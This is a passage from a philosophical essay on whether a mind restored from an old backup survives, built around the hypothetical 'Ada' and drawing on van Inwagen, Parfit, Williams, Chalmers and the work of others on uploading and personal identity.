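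One of the monks suggests that God collected the old manuscript's atoms and put each of them back in its place. Van Inwagen does not think this helps, because the ink would now be where it is through God's action and not Augustine's. He compares this to a parent who accidentally knocks down a house of toy blocks that his daughter built that morning, then puts every block back where she had put it. The rebuilt house is the parent's work and not hers.

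Unlike a manuscript, a living person holds himself together, because the processes that make up his life keep his atoms in place. Van Inwagen later based a criterion of identity on this, which Atkinson (2016) sets out in *Conceivability, possibility and the resurrection of material beings*. An organism at one time is the same as an organism at another if and only if the same life is going on in both. A life here is an event that maintains an organism's internal structure. Once something has properly disrupted it, van Inwagen says, it "can never begin again". In the 1978 paper he allows that if the processes of life restarted in a corpse that had not decayed too far, the result might well be the same man, since his atoms would still be roughly where his life had left them. On his account, a cremated man could not be brought back.

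Ada's case is closer to the cremation, and closer still to another of van Inwagen's examples. In it, God gathers the atoms that made up van Inwagen's body when he was ten, perhaps none of which are in him now, and arranges them as they were in 1952. If restoring the arrangement restored the person, the boy and the man standing opposite him could each truthfully say that he was Peter van Inwagen, and each could tell the other "You are me". Starting Ada's March state in July would have produced much the same situation, with data in place of atoms.

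Van Inwagen's solution was to suppose that people are never wholly destroyed. Perhaps God takes away each corpse, or just the brain, at the moment of death and leaves a replica to burn or rot. In a 1997 postscript, he withdrew his claim that this was the only way to raise the dead. He compared his earlier self to the physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than 20 million years. Kelvin's sums were correct for the only energy source he could conceive of, but nobody had yet discovered nuclear physics. Van Inwagen still leaned towards thinking that God would have to preserve some remnant of each person.

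A stored state does not seem to be such a remnant, because van Inwagen has in mind a piece of the person, such as a brain, and the disk was never a piece of Ada. The disk is more like the parent's memory of where the blocks stood. The second house matches the first only because the parent remembered it, and van Inwagen still counts it as a new house.

Van Inwagen's choice of examples may favor his conclusion, however. A manuscript is Augustine's, in the sense the monks care about, only if Augustine wrote it out himself, so a rewritten one doesn't qualify. It isn't obvious that people are like manuscripts in this respect. Van Inwagen also says that a man reassembled by God would speak no language and have no memories, and would only appear to. This is hard to believe of the restored person, whose knowledge of Ada's childhood comes from Ada through a traceable chain of causes.

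A principle of Olson's explains why such a chain might still be too weak. He thinks a material thing has to cause its own continued existence. It may need outside help, such as food or medical care, but that help cannot be the only cause. In March, Ada's process determined which values went onto the disk. After that she contributed nothing, and the operators and their equipment did the rest.

### Ada on the shelf

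If a watchmaker takes a watch apart to clean it and then reassembles it, the customer gets her own watch back. This seems to be a problem for Locke's claim that a thing cannot begin to exist twice, because a set of loose parts does not seem to be a watch. Either the watch existed while it was in pieces, or it stopped existing and began again. Someone who thinks that restoration makes a new person can accept either description, because in both the watch is rebuilt from its original parts. If the watchmaker had melted the parts and made new ones from a drawing, the customer could reasonably object that the result was not her watch.

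The toy house also had all its old parts, yet van Inwagen counts it as new. The difference may be that a worn cog still has the shape that fits it to its neighbours, while a wooden block keeps no trace of where it stood. The parts of a watch preserve much of its organisation while they lie on the tray. None of Ada's parts preserved anything through the fire, and her stored state is more like the drawing. geoffreyhacker makes the same point about a chair in *The Metaphysics of Personal Identity*, a blog post about two novels whose characters keep backups of themselves. Somebody who rebuilds the chair atom by atom from a complete specification gets another chair of the same type.

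People who believe that Ada came back would do better to say that she did not exist for a week, and to reject Locke's principle for persons, than to say that she lay dormant on the disk. Dormancy would give her only one beginning, as Locke's principle requires, but the same record was on the disk in June, while Ada was learning the cello. The record was not Ada then, or she would have been both playing and inert. If it *became* Ada on 1 August, it did so without changing, because of a fire somewhere else. Whether the record was Ada would then depend on something extrinsic to it, as in the closest-continuer theory.

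They have some room to do so, because it is not clear what is wrong with a gap as such. Olson mentions that Corabi and Schneider argued in 2012 that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that material things cannot have such gaps. He says he does not understand their argument. He suspects that if gaps are impossible, it is because things have to cause their own continuation, and a thing that does not exist cannot cause anything.

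If the operators had only paused Ada for the week, on a machine that stayed safe, this problem would not have arisen. Van Inwagen allows for something similar in organisms. According to Atkinson, he thinks a life can be "squeezed" without being disrupted, and that the organism then still exists.

### Surgery on a silent brain

Surgeons sometimes temporarily stop a patient's brain activity, and Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who campaigns for brain preservation, bases an argument for uploading on this fact. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) tells of a man with a bulging artery deep in his brain that is about to burst. His doctor proposes to cool the brain to 10 °C and stop his heart and blood flow for an hour, so that surgeons can reach the artery without catastrophic bleeding. His neurons will not communicate at all at that temperature. The man concludes that nobody could come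 back from an hour of brain death and refuses the operation. He dies a week later, and years afterwards his son says that bad philosophy killed him.

Although the man is fictional, the operation is real. Hayworth calls it profound hypothermia and circulatory arrest, and says surgeons have used it on a limited scale since the late 1950s. He says it halts all patterned activity between neurons for up to an hour, and that hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to lead "high-functioning lives". But he gives no memory test results, and a patient can function well with some memories missing. The review by McKenzie and colleagues is better evidence about memory.

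Hayworth uses these cases to argue that what makes someone a particular person is the memories, skills and habits stored in the brain's wiring, rather than what they are aware of at a given moment. He argues that momentary awareness is small and hardly personal. If he and his friend John stood in turn in the same corner of a room, they would have almost the same view. If a stroke destroyed his ability to understand speech while he was hiking alone, he might not notice until his wife spoke to him at home. The stored information sets him apart from John, and the operation leaves it intact. Since Hayworth thinks that only this information matters, he concludes that a computer could carry it just as well. In his picture of the year 2110, technicians start an upload in a state like that of a patient waking from the surgery, and asking whether the upload is really the same person seems as silly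 as asking this about the patient.

The operations do refute one version of the gap argument. If a person were a stream of neural activity that ended for good whenever it stopped, hundreds of patients would have died during surgery and been replaced by new people. The operations also weaken the comparison with a concert, since a concert can continue after an interval, at least if the same band returns to the same stage.

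The patient's brain stayed in her skull throughout the operation. Van Inwagen could accept every one of these cases without changing his mind, because nothing scattered her matter and nobody rebuilt her from a description. The operation stops the brain's activity but preserves its matter and structure. It can therefore show that a person can survive without that activity for an hour, but not whether her survival depended on the matter or the structure, because she kept both. Chalmers makes the same distinction. He thinks it would be natural to compare someone whose frozen brain was revived to a person waking from a long coma, but whether an upload made from the frozen brain counts as survival depends on one's view of uploading in general.

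Hayworth could ask what the matter contributes, given that the body keeps replacing its atoms anyway. Olson would answer that the body replaces them a few at a time, while the rest hold the structure in place. That distinction is clear enough for a human patient but less clear for Ada. Suppose her operators save her state to a disk one evening, switch the machine off, and load the state back into the same machine in the morning. The chips are the same, as the patient's brain was, but overnight they held none of her state. Anyone who says that she survives this but not the fire has to explain how keeping the same chips helps her survive when they were empty. Someone who says instead that she died in the evening has to identify something other than the chips that corresponds to the patient's brain.

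## The view that psychological continuity is what counts

Ada might not mind that her chips held nothing of her overnight. The mind that started in the morning had the same memories and plans as the mind that shut down the evening before, and it had them because the earlier mind did. Many philosophers think a person's survival requires nothing more. On their view, you will exist tomorrow if someone then has a mental life that resembles yours and develops from it in the right way, whatever that person is made of. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 34% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. Of those who held the psychological view, 67% thought that a traveller survives the teletransporter and 22% that he dies. Of those who held the biological view, 12% thought he survives and 70% that he dies.

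This view gives less support than one might expect to the claim that Ada survives the fire, even though it seems ideal for people with backups. The mind of the woman who wakes on 8 August develops from Ada's mind as it was on 1 March, not from the mind that was running when the fire broke out.

### From memory to chains of memory

John Locke tied identity to consciousness of the past. In his story, the man with the cobbler's body and the prince's memories is "accountable only for the Prince's actions" (quoted from the lecture notes *Williams on expectations and the self*, 2006). In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit reports Locke's claim that nobody can have committed a crime unless he now remembers doing so. By that test, the woman of 8 August did not fall out with Ada's brother, because she does not remember doing so.

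Parfit understands the reluctance to punish people for what they cannot remember, but thinks memory alone is not a plausible criterion of identity. Wiley and Koene (2016) discuss the classic objection, which Thomas Reid raised in 1785, in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. An old man remembers his middle age, and in middle age he remembered his boyhood, but he has now forgotten his boyhood completely. If memory makes someone the same person, the old man is the middle-aged man, and the middle-aged man is the boy, but the old man is not the boy. This is a contradiction, because identity is transitive.

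Modern versions of the view solve this by using two relations. A person at one time is psychologically *connected* to a person at another if there are enough direct links between them, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that somebody forms and later carries out, or a lasting belief or trait. They are psychologically *continuous* if a chain of connections joins them:

x = s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ = y

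The old man has no direct connection to the boy, but a chain of direct connections links them through middle age. Continuity is transitive because a chain from the boy to the middle-aged man and another from the middle-aged man to the old man form one longer chain.

### Minds in storage

The links in a chain of psychological continuity need the right sort of cause, and Bernard Williams asked what sort in his 1970 paper "The Self and the Future". He noted that remembering an experience, in the ordinary sense of the word, seems to require that the experience caused the present knowledge by a route entirely within the body, but he doubted that we need to be so strict. Suppose technicians extract the information from a man's brain, keep it in a device while they repair or even renew the brain, and then put it back. According to *Williams on expectations and the self*, Williams thought it would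 be "exaggerated" to insist that this man could not have his old memories.

This is very close to a backup. If Williams was right, the restored person's memories of Ada's childhood are not fake merely because Ada's state spent months on a disk. But his technicians return the information to the head it came from, and the man does not appear to lose any time. Williams was also making a point about memory, not about who the man is.

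Williams also argued against the psychological view. Suppose somebody tells A that he will be in severe pain tomorrow, but that an operation will first erase all his memories. A will presumably still be afraid. Williams then makes the operation more drastic in stages. It also changes A's character, then gives him invented memories, then memories that fit a real man, B, and then memories copied from B's brain, leaving B as he was. In the last version, the surgeons also put A's memories into B. None of these additions seems to give A a reason to stop being afraid, but the last version is the kind of case that usually persuades people that A and B have exchanged bodies. *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that Williams relied on this fear and on the conviction that a person's continued existence is all or nothing.

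However, A's body stays alive at every stage, so there is always a body whose pain he can fear. After the fire, nothing comparable remains of Ada. Williams's argument is therefore more relevant to rollback, in which an operator overwrites her while her machine is still running, than to restoration.

Sydney Shoemaker imagined a case closer to what Ada's operators did. In a *brain-state transfer*, as Goldwater describes it, a machine imposes the states of one brain on another without moving any matter. Shoemaker found it plausible that the person would move with the states, but admitted that he could not reconcile this with the idea that a mind is an individual substance. Goldwater thinks the two ideas are incompatible, for the reason he drew from the fax machine.

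Psychological theorists disagree about Shoemaker's machine. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber distinguishes a *narrow* view, on which the causal links must run through one continuing piece of mental hardware, from a *wide* view, on which any kind of cause is enough. If the machine wipes the first brain as it writes to the second, it destroys one set of mental capacities and creates a matching set elsewhere. The person survives on the wide view but not on the narrow one, which Weber thinks is arguably standard. Ada's hardware burned, so restoration can save her only on the wide view.

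### Parfit's two journeys to Mars

Parfit defends the wide view with a story in two parts. In the first, he enters a teletransporter to travel to Mars and presses a green button. A radio signal carrying the record of his cells takes three minutes to reach Mars. About an hour after he pressed the button, somebody wakes up there who remembers pressing it and has the same cut on his lip that Parfit got shaving that morning.

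Several years and many journeys later, he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner makes the record without destroying the traveller, so he can talk to himself on Mars by video. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. His replica on Mars tries to comfort him. The replica loves the same woman, will help look after the children, and will finish the book he is writing. Parfit calls this the *Branch-Line Case*. They seem to be two people, since they can talk to each other and each feels only his own pinches.

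Parfit denies that the prospect facing the man on Earth is almost as bad as ordinary death, though most of us would conclude that the man is about to die and that the replica is little consolation. Parfit argues that what matters is *Relation R*, which is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and he thinks that any cause is the right kind. The blogger Edralis explains that, on this account, personal identity is Relation R with the added condition that it holds between only two people. Identity can hold only one-to-one, but Relation R can hold between one person and two later ones, which is how Parfit (1993) explains cases like that of the divided brain in *The indeterminacy of identity*.

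People who resist this view often feel that a copy would lack some deeper connection to them. Parfit replies, in a line Edralis quotes, that "What I fear will be missing is always missing." He thinks that even on an ordinary night, you are linked to the person who wakes only by the kind of facts that link a traveller to his replica.

For someone who pays for backups, this view makes a copy look better only by making ordinary survival look less special. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* makes a similar argument against people who hope to survive as posthumans. If they adopt a revised view of identity on which uploading is possible, they have to explain why survival is still worth wanting, and the paper argues that the main attempts to do so are either defective or incompatible with transhumanism.

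### A branch that ended before the other began

Two chains of psychological continuity lead from Ada's state on 1 March. One runs through the cello and the quarrel to the fire. The other goes directly from the save to the woman who wakes 160 days later. No chain leads from the Ada in the fire to the woman who wakes. Restoration is therefore a kind of delayed branching, in which one branch ends before the other begins. The branching would have been obvious if the operators had started the March state in March, because both branches would have run at the same time.

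The Ada of 31 July is in much the same position as the dying man in the Branch-Line Case, whose replica remembers pressing the button but not the conversation with the attendant. However, Ada's branch is five months long, his lasts a few days, and her replica has not woken yet. In discussing the man's short branch, Parfit compares it with taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of one's last waking minutes.

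*Fission, sameness, and survival*, a paper on the Branch-Line Case, argues that Parfit's own specifications let Relation R hold across branches as well as along them. If so, a chain can go back from July to March and then forward to August, and Ada survives the fire. But she would also survive it if the operators had started the March state in the spring and the second woman had been living across town ever since, and few people would find that comforting. The paper treats the result as a problem for Parfit, because a relation this broad may no longer capture what we ordinarily mean by survival.

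The obvious solution is to count only chains that run forward, from earlier states to the later states they cause. This also fits our reasons for caring about the future, since a person looks forward to finishing a book partly because her present plans will lead her to finish it. On this reading, the relation connects the woman of 8 August to the Ada of March but not to the Ada of July.

### Counting the branches

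One response to branching is the *no-branching rule*, which counts continuity as survival only if it does not branch. The story about Martian scanners is directed against this rule. Gustafsson (2019), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, argues that anyone who analyses identity in terms of a continuity relation needs such a rule, because these relations can typically run from one person to many. Without one, either identity is not transitive or several people can share a body at once. He adds that the form the rule should take is far from obvious, and finds the earlier proposals inadequate.

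Ada's case shows that the form of the rule matters. Suppose it forbids two continuers at the same time. Ada and the woman of 8 August never coexist, so both can be the Ada of March, and by transitivity they are one person who has lost five months of memories. But if the operators had foreseen the fire and started the March state on 31 July, the two would have overlapped for a day, and neither could have been the Ada of March during that day. It would be strange if Ada's survival depended on whether the March state was started before or after the fire.

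Suppose instead that the rule forbids two continuers even at different times. Then the woman who took up the cello was not the Ada of March, and the reason is something the operators did on 8 August, after the cellist had died. In the variant where two women wake on 8 August, neither is Ada under either version of the rule.

Michael Cerullo, a defender of branching, describes a similar case. Surgeons separate the halves of a brain and freeze the left half while the right half stays conscious. If the person survives only in the right half, what happens to them when somebody destroys it and thaws the left? Cerullo thinks theories that forbid branching can give only arbitrary answers. The frozen half is much like a backup, although it is an actual piece of the person.

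On Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, whether a later person is the original depends partly on how closely other candidates continue the original. Closeness has several dimensions, and Nozick allows people some say in how to weight them. Ada could perhaps make restoration easier to survive by caring more about her character than about which machine she runs on.

Resembling the original is not enough to make someone a continuer, though, because a continuer's features must come from the original's. The woman of 8 August is therefore not a continuer of the July Ada, since nothing about her depends on what Ada did after the save. She is a continuer of the March Ada, but by the time she wakes, the cellist has already become the March Ada's closest continuer. For her to be Ada, we would have to measure closeness to Ada's whole life, most of which came before the save. This seems reasonable,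 but Nozick's theory does not obviously require it. If two women wake, they tie for closest, as they did when the thief copied the disk.

David Lewis kept identity one-to-one by counting more people. On his account, a person is a series of momentary stages linked by Relation R, and two people can share stages just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Ada's case therefore always involved two people, who shared every stage up to the save. One then learned the cello and was later burned, while the other skipped from 1 March to 8 August. If two women wake, three people shared Ada's childhood. We say there was one person in February because the people who shared those stages had not yet separated.

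On Lewis's account, the restored woman is right about her age and did live through the childhood she remembers, both of which the successor view denies. But the July Ada still does not survive the fire, because she is a stage of only one of the two people, the one whose last stage was in the fire. The account also makes the number of people alive in February depend on what operators do in August. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* rejects shared stages and instead uses the distinction between types and tokens to permit branching, which brings back the difficulties of the type view.

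### Letting a person branch

Cerullo proposes *branching identity*, the view that consciousness can continue in several people, each with an equal claim to the past. Wiley and Koene recommend the same solution, in which minds can split into descendants equally close to their common ancestor. In *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, an article for the technology-ethics institute IEET, Wiley explains that he resists theories that contradict how people see themselves from the inside. Each of the two women who wake on 8 August would sincerely say that she was Ada, and he would not want to overrule either.

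By Cerullo's definition, a later mind P2 continues the consciousness of an earlier mind P1 if it contains at least half of P1's psychological structure and starts running at any time afterwards. The woman of 8 August easily passes this test when P1 is the March Ada. She seems to pass even when P1 is the July Ada, because learning the cello and quarrelling with a brother change far less than half of a mind. But Cerullo also assumes that P2 consists only of components of P1, and none of the woman's components came from the July Ada.

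Cerullo avoids the hard questions about time, such as whether two uploads made a minute apart would share an identity, by limiting his definition to copies that start running at the moment of copying. His official theory therefore does not cover a state that has been stored for five months. In his practical advice, however, he recommends a form of uploading that destroys the brain, because a brain that survived the scan would continue as a separate branch and still face death. Ada's last five months were a branch of this kind.

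Cerullo's best evidence comes from epilepsy surgery. People can survive the loss of one hemisphere, and when surgeons cut most of the connections between the two, tests suggest that each has its own consciousness. Cerullo concludes that consciousness already branches. William Bauer replied in 2017 that the case for branching identity is too weak, and that it interprets such cases no better than Parfit does. His objection is understandable, because the tests may show that one stream of consciousness has become two, but they cannot show that both belong to the person who went into surgery. Someone who follows Parfit can say that each stream has Relation R to the patient without making that further claim.

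Transitivity also makes it hard to say what branching identity adds. If the two women who wake were both numerically identical to Ada, they would be identical to each other, but they are two different people. Cerullo avoids this contradiction by defining personal identity as continuity of consciousness, which one person can have with two later people. But then "both are Ada" means only that both continue Ada's consciousness, which is close to what Parfit already believed.

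Some experiments have suggested that people will count two individuals as the same person as a third without counting them as the same person as each other, which would mean that our ordinary concept of a person is looser than the logician's. The psychology paper *Is personal identity intransitive?* found that most participants do not judge this way when they have any reason to favour one candidate. They would have such a reason if Ada were still running when the operators started her backup, but not with the two women of 8 August, so people's intuitions may be less firm in that second case.

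### From slow replacement to a sudden copy

Chalmers has an argument for optimism that avoids the problem of branching by starting with only one candidate. Each month, technicians replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. Call him Dave₀ at the start and Daveₙ after n months. Chalmers's reasoning, with its two parts joined together, runs:

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
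2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀, because identity is transitive.
3. So Dave survives gradual replacement.
4. If Dave survives gradual replacement, he also survives instant uploading, which replaces the whole brain at once.
5. So Dave survives instant uploading.

Anyone who denies the first step will, when asked about smaller and smaller portions, eventually have to say that replacing a single neuron could kill Dave. That would be alarming, since neurons die in all of us. Chalmers adds that if Dave stays awake throughout, he has a single continuous stream of consciousness, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to think that Dave is still there. He defends the fourth step by speeding the process up from years to hours, then minutes, then seconds, and finds no point at which the speed should start to matter. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate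 stages are essential to preserving identity, as they are when carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time.

Goldwater attacks the fourth step by denying that "gradual uploading" is uploading. A sheet of paper may survive having its fibres gradually replaced, but replacing them is not faxing the sheet. Transmission needs a sender, a channel and a separate receiver, and replacing an object's parts sends nothing outside the object. Identity also holds only between a thing and itself, so if the object survives, there is no separate receiver. On this view, we cannot infer from Dave's survival with a silicon brain whether he could survive as data sent to another machine.

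The objection is strongest against the move from a brain to a distant computer. An instant replacement inside Dave's skull need not involve sending anything elsewhere, so the argument needs a further step to cover a copy in another place.

Wiley and Koene argue that slow replacement, instant replacement and scanning followed by copying must all preserve the person or all fail. Even in gradual replacement, each neuron's function moves perhaps 10 to 100 microns to the new device, and over a whole brain these moves add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. They therefore see no reason why a few metres across an operating theatre should matter. Adding the distances together proves little, since no single neuron's function moves far. Their better argument is that any limit on the distance a person could survive would be arbitrary. They say the same about speed, and note that even "gradual"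 replacement over 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second.

Weber replies that speed matters because an object persists only when its later states are caused mainly by its own established parts, and a new part takes time to become established. He uses this to explain why most of us think a car survives if mechanics replace its parts over many years, but not if they replace them all at once. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as established after three units of time. After ten units, 97 parts count as established if one has been replaced per unit, 85 if five have, and 70 if ten have. If all 100 are replaced at once, none do. Weber concludes that it is rational to expect to survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or copying.

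He considers Goldwater's complaint about the word "uploading" to be only about wording, but his own account gives a causal reason for drawing a line in nearly the same place. The weak point of his account is the notion of becoming established. A silicon neuron performs the same function in its first second as in its fourth, so someone who thinks only function matters will ask why the extra time makes a difference.

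### If the record has been waiting

Suppose the fire had broken out on 1 March, a moment after the save, and the disk had then lain in a drawer until August. There would have been a delay but almost no lost interval. If Dave can survive as an instant copy across the room, it is hard to see why he could not survive as one that starts a second, a minute or five months later, since the record does not change in storage. Wiley and Koene even allow for copies that start far in the future.

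Even so, a delay removes the best support for the argument. No stream of consciousness continues while the stored state is in the drawer, and by Weber's measure every part of the new process is new. The argument still helps people who hold the wide view, but it gives people who hold the narrow view no reason to change their minds.

In the real case, Ada lived on for five months after the save, which is a bigger difficulty than the delay. Wiley and Koene's comparison depends on every procedure producing the same result. They stipulate that the scan captures the brain at the moment when the technicians would otherwise have switched all the neurons over. If technicians had replaced Ada's hardware on 31 July, however quickly, the resulting woman could have played the cello. The woman restored on 8 August cannot play it, so she does not belong anywhere in that series of cases.

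Someone might construct another series in which the backup is one second old, then two, and so on up to 153 days. Wiley and Koene say that their own series differs from the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, because people agree that the two ends of the heap series differ but dispute whether the ends of theirs do. A series of ever older backups looks more like the heap, because hardly anyone would grieve over a lost second, but a forty-year-old backup would bring back somebody who had never met most of the people Ada loved.

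## The view that survival is a matter of degree or convention

Somewhere between the one-second-old backup and the forty-year-old one, it becomes doubtful that restoration would bring back the woman who was in the fire. If the question always has a definite answer, there must be an exact age at which a backup becomes too old, even though one a second newer would have been good enough. Saying that any lost interval is fatal would avoid an arbitrary cutoff, but it would also mean that Ada dies if her operators lose a single second. Parfit thought that such questions can lack an answer. On his view, once we know what happened to Ada's process, what the disk held, and what the woman of 8 August remembers and wants, there is nothing more to find out about whether Ada survived.

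### Empty questions

Parfit compared the survival of a person to that of a club. Suppose a club meets regularly for several years and then stops. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club, or founded another one just like it? Suppose also that the old club had no rule about this and that the members have no opinion. We could then know who came to every meeting and still have no answer, yet nobody would suspect that we had missed some fact about the club. Parfit called such a question *empty* because its two answers describe the same events in different words.

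Few people find this troubling about clubs. To extend it to people, Parfit argued that a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. *Personal Identity*, a survey of the field, distinguishes two claims called "reductionism". One is that we are not separately existing things, such as souls. The other is that there is no *further fact* about who is who, beyond the facts about brains, bodies and mental events. A philosopher can accept the first and reject the second, so disbelief in souls is not enough to make the question empty.

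Parfit's argument against a further fact uses a series of imaginary operations, in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. In the first operation they replace none, and Parfit wakes up. In the last they replace every cell, and the person who wakes is a copy of Garbo with none of his memories. The people in between resemble both. It would be absurd to say that Parfit survives every operation, including the last. A few cells somewhere in the series might make the difference between his living and dying, but nobody could ever find out which ones, since the people on either side of the line would be almost exactly alike. Parfit preferred to say that in the middle of the series there is no answer to whether he survives.

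Operators could build a similar series for Ada by overwriting more and more of the March state with values from a stranger's state. Many of these mixtures might not run as minds, and a defender of the further fact could say that the line falls somewhere among the failures. But operators could probably avoid most of the failures by swapping one memory or habit at a time.

The argument shows at most that some questions about survival are empty. Parfit did not doubt that he was the person who had eaten his breakfast. But he thought that if a traveller knows a replica of him will wake on Mars, he learns nothing more when somebody adds that the replica will be him. What remains for Ada are relations that come in degrees, such as how much of her mental life the woman of 8 August shares. (Schwitzgebel extends the idea to death itself.)

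### People who are always being replaced

In *What counts as death?*, a short essay prompted by imagining worlds of digital people, Holden Karnofsky credits his basic idea to Parfit but states it more bluntly. He thinks that in an important sense he stops existing every moment and a new person takes his place, while his memories create the illusion of one person continuing through time. He regards his future selves as other people, but cares about them much as he cares about friends because they will have his personality, relationships and unfinished projects. He thinks ordinary death is bad because it would end all those future selves.

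If this view is right, copying a person and destroying the original involves no loss that doesn't also occur in an ordinary minute of life. Karnofsky says he would think of it as teleporting, and that it would be "totally fine". If somebody made several copies of him, he would be all of them in the sense that he cares about them. In another sense he would be none of them, just as he is not his future selves.

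Parfit held that some questions about survival have no answer, whereas Karnofsky answers that nobody survives even a minute. His main reason is that the man he was ten years ago feels like a different person whose memories he happens to have, so his relation to himself a minute from now should be the same kind of thing, only much weaker. But one can just as easily reason in the other direction, because a series of small steps does not by itself show which end to start from. Chalmers started from the conviction that Dave survives each small replacement and concluded that he survives all hundred.

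Many people would find it horrifying to believe that they vanish every second. Karnofsky suggests that they try believing it for a week, and predicts that they will soon feel and act normally, because concern for one's future selves serves the same purpose as concern for oneself. His prediction may well be right, but it shows only that people can live with the belief. *You Survive Teletransportation* (2022) also argues that there is no relevant difference between being teletransported and living on in the ordinary way, and concludes that anyone who survives one survives the other. But it allows that the argument may leave us little selfish reason to care about surviving either.

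Constant replacement removes one obstacle to Ada's survival, the lack of a psychological chain from the Ada of 31 July to the woman of 8 August. Ada can care about this woman because they have a great deal in common. But restoring her differs from teleporting her, because the Ada restored from the March state does not inherit the cello playing that each Ada ordinarily passes on to the next. Karnofsky writes in a footnote that he cares less about whether his future selves exist than about the stories, projects and relationships that would end with them. By that standard, the fire ended whatever Ada had begun since March, unless someone else carries it on.

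### What a restored person would need from other people

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that other people, such as Ada's friends, help to determine whether she survives. They think that personal identity is largely a social construction, and that debates about uploading go wrong by treating identity as a fact that science or argument could reveal.

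They describe two ways in which a society can make something what it is. In *causal* construction, the thing can outlast the society, as a wristwatch would still be a wristwatch if the society that made it collapsed. In *constitutive* construction, the thing depends on continued acceptance, as a prime minister holds office only as long as others accept the procedure that put her there. Seen from outside, being Ada is like holding office, because it is a bundle of roles, rights and relationships that she keeps only while others recognise them. Seen from inside, it is more like the watch, because her upbringing and the people around her gave her most of her sense of who she is.

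Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. The fourteenth was born in 1935, and two years later Tibetan Buddhists recognised him as the reincarnation of the thirteenth. Candidates may have to recount their previous life or pick out their predecessor's belongings. The predecessor's disciples then raise the chosen child in his traditions, and the child learns to behave as they expect. Bamford and Danaher offer this as a case in which a society has made the transfer of identity work by believing in it, and they do not ask readers to believe in reincarnation.

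When several children qualify, Tibetan tradition allows one to be chosen by divination with balls of dough. A similar method could be used to choose between the two women who wake on 8 August. Walker thought it would be arbitrary to draw lots for the real *Hamlet*, but a lottery is a reasonable way to fill a position. If being Ada is partly a position, the divination would be a way of giving it to one of the women, and the result wouldn't reveal anything about her.

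Bamford and Danaher also discuss memory loss. They treat a personal identity as information stored partly in one person's brain and partly in photographs, surroundings and the memories of everyone who knows her. Scott Bolzan lost access to his past through severe amnesia, but people who knew him helped him resume his old identity. Benjaman Kyle had no such help and had to form a new one. The restored woman has lost much less than either man. Her brother can tell her about the quarrel, and her cello teacher can describe the lessons, although hearing about them won't teach her to play.

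She would therefore need people who remember Ada and are willing to believe that she is back. Bamford and Danaher list features that would make this easier to believe, and she has several of them. The stored state is detailed, and her new machine is the same make as the old one. After an absence of seven days, her job and friendships would still be there, whereas after several decades most of the people who knew her would have moved on or died. Her main difficulty is how abruptly she has changed. People are not usually surprised if a friend they have not seen for ten years has new interests and has forgotten some old conversations, but the same changes overnight would alarm them. When she greets her brother warmly on 8 August, he will notice that something is wrong.

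Bamford and Danaher agree with Hayworth that it is bad philosophy to think brain death would end a person even if doctors could reverse it. But they add that this belief would be self-fulfilling if most people held it.

Bamford takes the idea further than Danaher does. He holds that there is no objective truth about which identity belongs to which human being, only beliefs about it. Danaher suspects that this leaves something out, since a hermit who has lived his whole life alone would surely still have some identity, however impoverished. Bamford replies that the hermit's beliefs about himself are enough to give him an identity.

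A more serious problem arises from their claim that false memories can matter to identity as much as true ones. Their example is a wrongful conviction, which changes how others treat a man and how he sees himself, but does not make him the man who committed the crime. If identity depended only on beliefs, a town that unanimously convicted the wrong man could not be mistaken about who did it. The social account explains how the restored woman might come to live as Ada, but it is less convincing about what would make it correct for her to do so.

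### The feuding inventors

A society with backups would need a rule about restored people even if philosophers never agreed on one. Walker suggests choosing the rule by its effects. If the metaphysical arguments for and against somaticism, the bodily view of survival, are evenly balanced, he thinks we may ask which view would be better as a *public norm*, the rule society uses for legal and social purposes. He assumes, without arguing for it, that practical ethics can help settle a metaphysical question in this way.

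Walker imagines two inventors, McCoy and Hatfield, who have built the first replicating machine and want to kill each other. McCoy thinks he would survive as a replica, while Hatfield is a somaticist. If the public norm is somaticism, McCoy can kill Hatfield and then step into the machine. The authorities will record a murder and a suicide, and they will have to release the man who steps out, whom Walker calls McCoyson, because he did not exist at the time of the crime. By his own beliefs, McCoy has escaped punishment. Walker also imagines a philosopher who bombs a conference, replicates himself and applies for the jobs of the people he killed.

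If the public norm is psychological continuity, the machine gives neither inventor a reason to kill. Hatfield would regard using the machine as suicide, and McCoy knows that the police would arrest his replica. Walker concludes that somaticism would do harm as a public norm, and that this is some reason to reject it.

McCoy's replica is up to date, and an older backup would make the case harder. Suppose that McCoy saves his state on Monday and first thinks of killing Hatfield on Tuesday. On Wednesday he kills Hatfield and then destroys himself, knowing that somebody will restore him from Monday's record. If only psychological chains that run forward in time count, the restored man is not the killer, so McCoy escapes under Walker's preferred norm too. Society could adopt a broader norm, or it could hold restored people responsible for what their predecessors did without claiming that they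 are the same people. But a somaticist society could hold replicas responsible in the same way, and then somaticism would no longer encourage murder.

Walker therefore makes a better case for what a society should do about replicas than for who they are. He also considers banning the machine, but objects that a ban would end the lives of people who could escape death only by replication. A somaticist would reject this objection because she thinks replication saves nobody.

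### What philosophers and other people say

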